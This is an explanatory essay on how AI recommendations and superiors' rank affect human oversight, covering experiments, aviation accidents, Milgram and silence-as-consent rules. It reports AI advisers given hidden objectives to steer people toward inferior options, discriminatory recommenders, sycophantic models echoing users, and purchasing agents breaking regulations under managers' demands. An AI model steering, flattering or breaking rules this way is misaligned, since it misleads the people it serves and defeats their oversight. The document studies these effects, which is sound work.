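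The most recent figures come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary published by the consultancy Okoone in August 2026. Evaluators who saw no recommendation matched the model's verdict in 54 percent of cases. Those who saw one agreed with it about 75 percent of the time, whether or not it came with a rationale. The advice therefore changed about 46 percent of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, a figure known as the persuasion rate.

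The researchers used the judgments of four experts to classify decisions as right or wrong. Recommendations alone brought the evaluators' decisions closer to the experts' judgments, but adding a rationale removed that gain. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject. They advanced fewer entries that the experts would have turned down, but they also rejected more that the experts wanted to keep. The overall agreement rate was about the same with and without rationales, so it would not have revealed these differences.

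The 2025 version was more favorable to the tool. It reported that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening, with no difference in quality between them. The rationales did not make decisions more accurate than bare recommendations in either version. The benchmark is a matter of opinion, because nobody yet knows which of these early-stage ideas would have worked. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model would probably give better recommendations and write more convincing rationales, and the experiment can't show which change would matter more.

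The early account also has some evidence on how people resist. Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more when the model recommended failing an entry on factual criteria were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale to examine. This suggests that a rationale can help someone who is already checking. It could also be that people who disagreed went looking for reasons.

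Explaining how a tool works, rather than why it made a particular recommendation, may not help much either. In an experiment reported by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after they had the algorithm explained to them and used it for several rounds.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas to compare the influence of a simulated AI with that of human peer pressure. Some participants joined a video call with six other people, all working for the researchers, and heard four of them give answers that went against common moral norms before answering themselves. Others heard the same kind of answers from a synthetic voice that they believed to be an AI, with or without a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The voice influenced people more when it gave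 reasons, and the researchers describe its influence in that case as comparable to that of the human majority. The result needs caution because the paper describes its main measure inconsistently. It defines the measure as distance from a control group's answers, but then treats a smaller distance as more conformity to the advice, even though the advice contradicted those answers.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

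The most detailed evidence on professionals working alone with a current AI agent comes from a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether the experts do make those decisions.

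Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, each analyzed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service for farms and wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. Its board had set a threshold of about a 3 to 4 percent increase in productivity. The analysts had to submit an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

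On the way they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them along with the final recommendation:

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Adjusting for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences |
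| Farms covered | Full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

The comparison method is a typical case. An analyst can compare the productivity of farms inside and outside the program while adjusting for other differences between them, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's productivity changed over time. Both approaches rely on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm, so competent analysts may disagree about which to use.

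A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions gave the agent this preference and told it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the preferences, and according to Cornelißen none guessed.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option that the agent favored 86 percent of the time. A coin flip set the agent's preference, so participants would have matched it 50 percent of the time if they had ignored it. The persuasion rate is therefore 72 percent. The agent also swayed participants who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

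The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the earlier choices also shaped the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the four analytical preferences alone, compared with 61 percent if they always guessed the more common one. So an analyst could reject the agent's view on whether to extend the program and still reach a conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

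Several of the mechanisms appear in the transcripts. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, so its answer was often the first the participant saw. In 39 percent, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent did not deceive anyone, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

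Afterward the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. An auditor who asked these reviewers for their reasons would therefore have received fluent, relevant ones but learned little about where they came from.

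Both options were defensible in every decision in the trial, so following the agent was not an error, and the 86 percent figure does not measure the catch rate. Someone with no strong view loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. The trial had no human adviser for comparison, so a knowledgeable colleague who argued for one side might have been just as influential.

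The result may also not extend to other settings, because the trial used a single task with synthetic data and an agent explicitly instructed to favor one side. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that neither experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably predicted less deference. Expertise did seem to help in Iqbal's study, possibly because that task had invalid solutions for an expert to find.

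Removing the agent would have made the work worse. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and in 6 percent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. But although the analysts became more accurate on questions with a right answer, they also became less independent on questions without one.

That loss could matter more across an institution than in any one report. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. A second analyst using the same agent would therefore be a poor check on the first. If several teams consult the same model, their agreement may look like independent confirmation when it largely reflects the model's usual choices.

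### When the advice is wrong or discriminatory

People also follow AI advice that researchers have designed to be bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked 233 people to rate options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each situation had one best option and three inferior ones, and some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior one.

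These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Most participants still called the advisers helpful, including 86.8 percent of those who got financial advice from the adviser with a hidden objective but no special persuasion techniques. Because these advisers were designed to mislead, the experiment is a poor guide to how often reviewers miss a tool's ordinary errors. But it does show that a reviewer's satisfaction with a tool is little evidence that its advice is good.

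Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to detect, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, at first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions. Four candidates had equal credentials, and some suggestions favored candidates of one race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the participants' choices came to reflect the bias. As in the Anthropic trial, the problem was visible only across many decisions.

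*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system.

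Choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some apparent deference to a biased tool may therefore be agreement with it.

The team has changed how it describes the amount of deference. An early abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reported that overseers followed the AI's advice 55 percent of the time, regardless of bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the group within the Centre that ran the study, later wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". These statements could both be true, because someone who picks between two candidates without looking at the advice will match it about half the time. The 55 percent may therefore include very little deference.

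Either way, the equal rates are a bad sign for oversight. If reviewers override wrong and right recommendations equally often, the catch rate *c* equals *f*, the share of right recommendations they mistakenly override. Review then improves decisions only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. The experiment does not prove that *c* equals *f*, because it compared two systems rather than right and wrong recommendations from the same system. But overseers who could recognize discriminatory advice should have followed the discriminatory system less.

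### People who distrust the tool

Researchers have long studied people who reject good algorithmic advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion after finding that people avoided an algorithm they had seen make mistakes, even though it forecast better than humans did. But in other tasks, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Venerina and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that aversion tends to be stronger when a task calls for subjective or moral judgment.

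One difference between the two results is whether people see the algorithm fail. Forecasters who learn the outcome can lose trust after a mistake. A reviewer who rejects a grant application or insurance claim often never finds out whether the recommendation was right, so they have fewer chances to become skeptical. A nurse, however, may see several false sepsis alarms in a week. Aversion is not real oversight either, because a person who rejects every recommendation catches all the bad ones but makes an error on every good one.

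Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both automatic and selective deference in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants followed negative advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This effect, which the researchers call selective adherence, was also similar for the algorithm and the expert.

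The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens, and the civil servants' results suggest that deference can weaken after a public failure.

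These results conflict less with the Anthropic trial than they appear to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted deference as automation bias only if people followed an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice, while Herdağdelen and colleagues compared their analysts' choices with chance. A person who defers heavily to any adviser who seems competent would show no bias on the first test and a large effect on the second. So part of what institutions call deference to AI may be ordinary deference to advice.

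The persuasion rate for reviewers working alone varied, so there is no single baseline for measuring the effect of a superior's presence. The rate was 72 percent for analysts choosing between defensible methods and 46 percent for evaluators screening proposals, and it may have been close to zero for the European recruiters and lenders. To measure the effect of rank, an experiment needs its own group of reviewers who do the same task with the same tool and no superior.

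### Options the reviewer never sees

All of these experiments gave people something to compare with the recommendation. In practice, a tool may remove the alternatives before the reviewer sees them, which Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls the triage trap. It differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, because the commander sees only one target and can only approve or reject it.

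Talbert uses an older case to distinguish automation bias from missing information. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews in Iraq trusted automated threat classifications over contradicting human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Those systems followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI. This was automation bias because the crews had the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. Telling them to be more skeptical might have helped, but it would not help a commander who does not know that a second target existed.

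The distinction also affects what institutions can measure. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 1,000 applicants and passes 20 to a recruiter, who catches every mistake among them. If the tool wrongly excluded 50 strong applicants, neither the agreement rate nor the catch rate would show it, because both cover only the recommendations that reached a reviewer. To find those applicants, someone would have to sample the 980 rejected files.

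The Anthropic trial is an intermediate case. The analysts could have chosen the other option at any time, and as professionals they probably knew most of the methods involved. But the agent seldom presented the case for that option, and in many decisions the analyst did not ask for it. A reviewer can more easily recover an option they could in principle think of themselves than one that only the system has the data to identify.

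Talbert's evidence for the triage trap is mainly illustrative, and he doesn't estimate how common the trap is. In one training exercise, he played on the opposing side, which used an AI system to monitor hotel surveillance feeds. A man in a simple disguise left through a side exit with his head lowered. The system did not recognize him, so it moved that feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage and spotted him by his uneven gait, but only looked because another sensor had suggested that he was no longer in the building.

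## What does a difference in rank add?

The analysts, evaluators and recruiters in these experiments had no superior present. On a hospital ward or in a cockpit, someone senior has often taken a position before the reviewer speaks, so a reviewer who disagrees has to contradict a person as well as a tool. Almost all the evidence on how people behave in that situation comes from settings without AI, much of it from aviation.

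### Captains and first officers

Elwyn Edwards, a British ergonomist, wrote in the 1970s about the authority gradient between a captain and the rest of the crew. If it is too steep, juniors do not challenge the captain, and if it is too flat, nobody may take charge. The best-known example of a steep gradient is the collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife on March 27, 1977, which killed 583 people. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* explains that both flights were there only because of a bombing at Gran Canaria's airport. A KLM crew began its takeoff in fog while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along the same runway.

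The KLM captain was the airline's chief flying instructor, according to the Ministerio de Fomento's *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM* (1978). When he first opened the throttles, his first officer told him they had no clearance from air traffic control, and he stopped. Moments later he started the takeoff roll, still without permission to take off. Aviation Safety Network reports that the tower told KLM to stand by just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were on the runway, and that the overlapping messages caused a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer heard enough of what followed to ask whether Pan Am was "not clear then". When he repeated the question, the captain answered with an emphatic yes and kept going. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists that reply among the captain's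 actions that caused the accident.

Both juniors spoke. The first officer stated what was missing, and the captain acted on it. The engineer asked a question, which the captain could answer without changing anything. But the aircraft was already accelerating when the engineer spoke, so the wording may not explain why the captain responded differently.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had faulted the crew. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 of the 70 cases, the board considered the unchallenged mistake a cause of the accident.

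First officers would lead that count even if rank had no effect. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, and the pilot who is not flying does most of the monitoring. The types of mistake that went unchallenged are more informative:

| Type of error | Errors identified | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
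| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness | 19 | 13 | 68% |

One example of a tactical decision error is continuing a landing that the crew should have abandoned. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) suggests that a first officer may hesitate to point out such an error because questioning a decision can look like an attack on the captain's authority, whereas a reminder to switch on a transponder is hard to dispute. Most of the unchallenged tactical errors were also failures to act. These offer no obvious moment to object, so a first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to correct the mistake.

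The figure for situational awareness is probably high for a different reason. If both pilots misunderstand where the aircraft is or what it is doing, the first officer has no objection to hold back. The NTSB could not tell whether crew members had noticed an error and stayed silent or had never noticed it. Rank may contribute to the failure to notice as well as to the silence, since a first officer who trusts an experienced captain may check less carefully.

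### Speaking up and being heeded

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. The transcripts contained more than 14,000 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Someone in the crew voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. That count includes concerns raised by captains, but junior crew members were not significantly less likely than captains to raise one overall.

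Juniors were less likely to speak up at airlines from countries whose culture is more accepting of inequalities of power, as measured by an index of power distance. They were about 1.5 times less likely to speak up when the airline's home country scored 50 points higher, which is half the scale.

Noort and colleagues also coded how others responded to concerns. They usually acknowledged the concern or acted on it, so juniors who spoke up were not simply ignored. Every response was favorable in 82 accidents, while 33 accidents had repeated dismissals or silence. The paper reports that juniors were listened to less well than captains, but the test statistic printed for this comparison does not match its significance level, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Crews that listened poorly also voiced fewer concerns.

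These results are compatible with the NTSB's, because a first officer can mention the weather but say nothing about the altitude. Neither study can show how often rank defeats a correct objection, because when a challenge succeeds there is often no accident to investigate. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) analyzed 412 incidents and found that teams regained their awareness of the situation when members listened to concerns, which made the incidents less severe.

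For a junior reviewer without the final say, catching an error takes three steps:

catch rate = *n* × *s* × *h*

Here *n* is the share of errors the junior notices, *s* is the share of those the junior raises, and *h* is the share of those on which the superior acts. A junior who notices 80 percent of errors, raises 70 percent of those and persuades the superior in 60 percent of those cases has a catch rate of 34 percent. Better training in spotting errors could increase that rate to 42 percent at most, because the junior would still not raise some of the noticed errors and the superior would not act on others.

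### Hints in place of objections

Juniors often soften what they say. Linguists call this mitigated speech. Charlotte Linde (1988) studied transcripts of accidents and simulated flights and found that crew members softened their speech more when addressing a superior. Captains were also less likely to take up heavily softened suggestions. When Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu later asked pilots how they would get a colleague to change course, captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to choose hints.

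Before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, its first officer had doubts about the altimeter. In the transcript quoted by Noort and colleagues, he said he hated "the altitude jumping around" and that watching it gave him a headache. The captain, who was looking for the ground, did not respond. Noort and colleagues did not measure how bluntly each remark was worded, so their data cannot show whether blunter warnings worked better.

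The 1982 crash of Air Florida Flight 90 in Washington comes closest to the situation of a subordinate who doubts an AI recommendation that a superior has accepted. Ice had blocked the engines' pressure probes, and the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. During the takeoff roll, the first officer said several times that the reading was not right. The captain told him that it was. The first officer disagreed once more, then conceded that maybe it was. The aircraft struck a bridge, and 78 people died. The first officer had to contradict both an instrument and a captain who believed it, although a gauge is not an advisory tool.

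A hint lets a junior colleague raise a doubt without accusing anyone, and lets the superior ignore it without openly refusing. If a reviewer writes that a case "might be worth another look" but then approves it, the case still counts as approved, and an institution that later checks its records may find no trace of the disagreement.

### Orders in hospitals and laboratories

Medicine took up aviation's account of rank partly because its own hierarchy looked steeper. Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000) surveyed both professions and found that 97 percent of pilots, but only 55 percent of consultant surgeons, rejected a hierarchy in which senior people are closed to input from juniors. IHI's *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, part of a course for health workers, uses the flight engineer's question as a lesson for clinical teams.

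Noort and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Bromiley, a patient in England whose doctors could not secure her airway during anesthesia in 2005. A nurse told them that equipment for a surgical airway was ready, but they continued trying to insert a breathing tube. Some of the nurses later said they had known what was needed but had not known how to raise it.

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested nurses' deference in 1966. A stranger calling himself a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label set a maximum of 10. Hospital rules also prohibited taking such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses were about to give the dose, a harmless placebo, when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

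Rank and Jacobson found nearly the opposite in 1977. Nurses in their study received an order, in the name of a doctor on the hospital staff, for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug they knew. They were free to consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the dose. Hofling's nurses were told to give a fictitious drug and had only its label to weigh against the doctor's instruction. Juniors may therefore be much better at resisting rank when they know the subject and have someone to ask.

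The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the most famous experiments on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 65 percent of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram then changed the situation in several ways:

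| Variation | Volunteers who continued to the end |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 21% |
| Another apparent volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 0% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the volunteer does a side task | 93% |

Some volunteers in the telephone version secretly gave weaker shocks than they reported. Distance weakened obedience in Milgram's laboratory, but Hofling's nurses obeyed instructions given by telephone. This may be because the nurses carried out doctors' orders every day, while Milgram's volunteers had never met the experimenter. In the last variation, which most closely resembles nominal oversight, almost everyone went along when they had a minor part and another person gave the shocks.

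Later researchers found similar obedience in milder versions of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his volunteers at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 percent were willing to go further, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's study. In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten switches.

Researchers disagree more about what the experiments measured. Gina Perry found in Milgram's archives that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues (2020) found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers continued because they identified with the scientific project. They point out that the bluntest order, that people had no choice,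 was the least effective. In Burger's study, everyone who heard it refused.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, a reviewer who shares a superior's goals may be more compliant than one who merely fears the superior. But complying is easier for a reviewer than it was for Milgram's volunteers, who faced repeated orders to hurt someone. A reviewer usually gets no order and only has to leave a decision alone.

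### Contradicting the tool and the superior together

None of those juniors had an AI recommendation to deal with. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to start fluids after a sepsis alert, did: his charge nurse had accepted the alert and was telling him to act on it. A junior in his position first has to decide how much the superior's acceptance says about whether the tool is right. If *c* and *f* now describe the superior's overrides of wrong and right recommendations, then:

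odds that the tool is wrong, after approval = odds before × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose the junior thinks the tool is as likely to be wrong as right. If the superior catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 1 percent of good advice, the superior's approval should lower the junior's estimate of the chance that the tool is wrong from 50 to about 17 percent. If the superior approves everything, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. The calculation assumes that the superior's chance of catching the error does not depend on what made the junior suspicious.

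Deferring to a careful superior can therefore be good judgment. But a junior seldom knows what share of errors the superior catches, and an approval looks the same whether it took an hour or a second. If juniors treat every approval as careful, they will drop many correct objections.

Once a superior has accepted the tool's advice, a junior who says the tool is wrong also implies that the superior missed something. The superior now has a decision to defend, and the tool makes that easier because the superior can cite its output instead of relying on rank. In the Air Florida cockpit, the captain answered the doubt about the gauges by reading out the airspeed.

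Even if the junior objects clearly, the decision changes only if the superior reopens the case, and organizational rules can make that less likely. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, separate trust in a tool from the authority its output has in an organization. They imagine an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. In one version, staff can question its suggestions and a manager decides. In the other, the suggestions become default assignments, and employees have to justify any departure. The software is identical, but in the second version an employee who disagrees with it is also going against a management rule.

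### Experiments that combine rank and AI advice

Researchers have studied parts of this situation, but very few studies test it directly. For *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, Huang, George and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 doctors in Vellore, India, and 15 in Singapore about a hypothetical AI tool for choosing antibiotics. A few said colleagues would influence whether they used it, seniors more than peers. Some senior doctors in Vellore said that if they used the tool themselves, they would encourage juniors to use it too.

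The strongest statement about rank came from one junior doctor in Singapore, who said that if a senior did not want to follow the recommendations, "you as a junior do not have a choice". A junior might feel equally bound by a senior who accepts the recommendations, but the quotation covers only a senior who rejects them. The interviews also provide little evidence about juniors in India, where 27 of the 30 participants were consultants or more senior.

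Other interview research adds little. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, searched for qualitative studies published up to November 2023 and found seven that qualified. Only one had deliberately recruited people with experience of medical AI. Two, including the study by Huang and colleagues, dealt with doctors' direct authority over other professionals, and they had no common finding. Hofling's comparison is a reason to be cautious about all such interviews, since most of the nurses who only imagined the doctor's call said they would refuse.

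In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, Zhong (2024) tested two kinds of authority experimentally. Giving an adviser a formal position of authority did not significantly change people's decisions, whether the adviser was human or AI. Participants did make different and worse choices when an authority figure had the power to decide whether to punish them. Human and AI authority figures had a similar effect. This suggests that a title alone may have little influence and that people respond to what its holder can do to them. However, a laboratory title is weak compared with that of a consultant a junior doctor has worked under for years.

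Whether a workplace norm came from a superior or from colleagues made no significant difference to how participants rated an employee's regret in an experiment by Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), *Would I regret being different?* They asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee saw that either a superior or colleagues usually consulted an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee then followed or broke with that habit, and the client disliked the resulting report. Participants rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale.

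Regret was 0.16 points higher when the norm came from a superior (*p* = 0.106). The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.36, so the data are consistent with no effect of rank, but also with one larger than the significant 0.25-point increase from breaking the norm. The closest match to a junior reviewer's position is an employee who sees the superior use AI and asks a human instead. Regret averaged 3.42 in that group and 3.10 when colleagues had set the same example, a gap that could easily be chance with about 30 people in each group. The employee's choice was also written into the story, so the experiment measured imagined regret and not deference.

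*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) compared human and AI supervisors in six scenario experiments with 1,642 people. Participants said how much time, effort or money they would give to a good cause, received a supervisor's suggestion and then answered again. The researchers measured compliance with the same formula as the weight of advice. In the first experiment, about volunteering, compliance averaged 0.67 for a human supervisor and 0.34 for an AI one. The difference fell just short of significance when they adjusted for age, gender and knowledge of AI (*p* = 0.067). In the second, about walking for charity, the averages were 0.64 and 0.45.

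Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you, which participants felt less with an AI supervisor. If that is the mechanism, a human superior who endorses a tool could restore the social pressure that the tool lacks. The experiments did not test this, because the AI was the supervisor and no human had endorsed its advice. They also concerned generosity, so participants had no wrong recommendation to catch. Zhong found no gap between humans and AI, possibly because the authority figures in that experiment could punish people as well as judge them.

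None of these studies tested how a junior reviewer responds to a wrong AI recommendation that a superior has already accepted. The claim that rank makes oversight of AI worse is an inference from studies in cockpits, wards and laboratories that didn't involve AI. The inference is reasonable because it assumes only that people hesitate to contradict a superior about software much as they do about an altimeter or a drug. But nobody has measured how large the effect is, or whether an AI tool and a superior together influence a junior more than either does alone.

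### When the tool repeats the superior's view

A junior who sees the tool and the superior agree may count them as two separate opinions. But if the tool is a language model, it may just be repeating the superior's opinion because of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

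The problem persisted in later models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did.

Suppose a department head suspects a diagnosis, mentions it when asking a model about the case, and forwards the answer to a junior doctor for checking. The answer may favor that diagnosis because the question contained it. The junior doctor sees only a reasoned answer that matches the head's opinion. This involves no concealment, and the head may sincerely regard the answer as confirmation.

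The loss of information can be large. If the superior is right on a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time and the tool 90 percent, with unrelated errors, then their shared answer is right about 95 percent of the time when they agree. If the tool instead repeats the superior's view in half of all cases, their shared answer is right only 80 percent of the time. If it always repeats that view, their shared answer is right 70 percent of the time, no better than asking the superior alone. Repeating the superior's view half the time also halves the number of cases in which the tool contradicts a mistaken superior.

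The closest workplace evidence concerns managers' demands rather than their opinions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. A regulation required large purchases to come from certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was stated as a requirement, with no mention of fines or other pressure, ten of the twelve models always recommended a certified supplier. Demands from managers led to many recommendations that broke the rule. Pressure from employees could also bring a model back into compliance.

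A model can obey a manager without adopting the manager's beliefs, and these assistants also had instructions to keep costs down. Most of the models were open-weight systems, not the strongest available. Even so, the recommendation that reached a reviewer depended partly on what someone senior had asked for. A careful reviewer could often have noticed the violation, because the models mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of the study's more than 6,000 violations. In the rest, a reviewer would have needed to know the rule already.

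Sycophancy does not affect every advisory tool. A sepsis alarm that works from vital signs and laboratory results never receives the consultant's opinion, so that opinion can't influence its output. The consultant may still have based the opinion on the alarm. A superior may also repeat a tool's arguments without mentioning the tool, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. A junior would take this justification for experienced judgment, and would then find that the tool's output matched it.

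Asking a language model the same question again, without the superior's opinion in it, can show whether that opinion changed the answer. It can't show that the new answer is right, and a junior can try it only if someone tells them what the superior originally asked.

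## When is a superior's silence taken as consent?

Supervisors often don't reply when they are sent a copy of an AI tool's recommendation, and the sender goes ahead. Some institutions have a rule that no objection by a deadline counts as consent. In others, people just assume it does, and the supervisor may not know that anyone is treating her silence as consent.

### Rules that make silence count

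Diplomats formally treat silence as consent under what they call the silence procedure. NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003) explains that the alliance automatically adopts a proposal if no member country objects by a set deadline. On February 6, 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, NATO put decisions about defending Turkey under this procedure, with a deadline of February 10. France, Germany and Belgium objected on the morning of the deadline. Without their objections, military planning would have begun automatically, RFE/RL (2003) reported. Nine days later, the alliance authorized defensive measures through a committee that did not include France.

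The United Nations General Assembly adopted a similar procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting. Its *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) requires the Assembly's president to send every member state the draft, the exact deadline and instructions for objecting. States have at least 72 hours to object. An objection breaks the silence, and the president can then send the text back for more consultation. A revised draft must go through a new round. States that let a text pass may still publish a statement of their position, so their silence means that they accept its adoption, even if they disagree with parts of it. In June, the UN General Assembly (2020) announced that the silence had been broken on a draft about how to hold votes without a meeting.

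In the US Navy's version, command by negation, the officer in charge of a group of ships delegates functions such as air defense to subordinate commanders. They act immediately instead of waiting for a deadline to pass, and they keep the senior officer informed. The senior officer can cancel any of their actions. A subordinate may announce a plan with the phrase "unless otherwise directed". Allied navies call the same arrangement command by veto.

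Under command by negation, subordinates act without asking permission unless their commander objects. This helps when ships are far apart and an attack may arrive before permission does. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, adds that modern networks can give a commander more information than one person can process. But Schaub, a US Army major, disputes the common view that command by negation is the same as mission command, in which commanders state their intent and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. He argues that the Navy's doctrine still makes decisions unnecessarily burdensome. Commanders can also cancel only what they know about, so they must either follow everything their subordinates do or accept that their silence will not always mean consent.

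### Machines that act unless someone stops them

Engineers have to decide what an automated system should do when its operator does not respond. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated it roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
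| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
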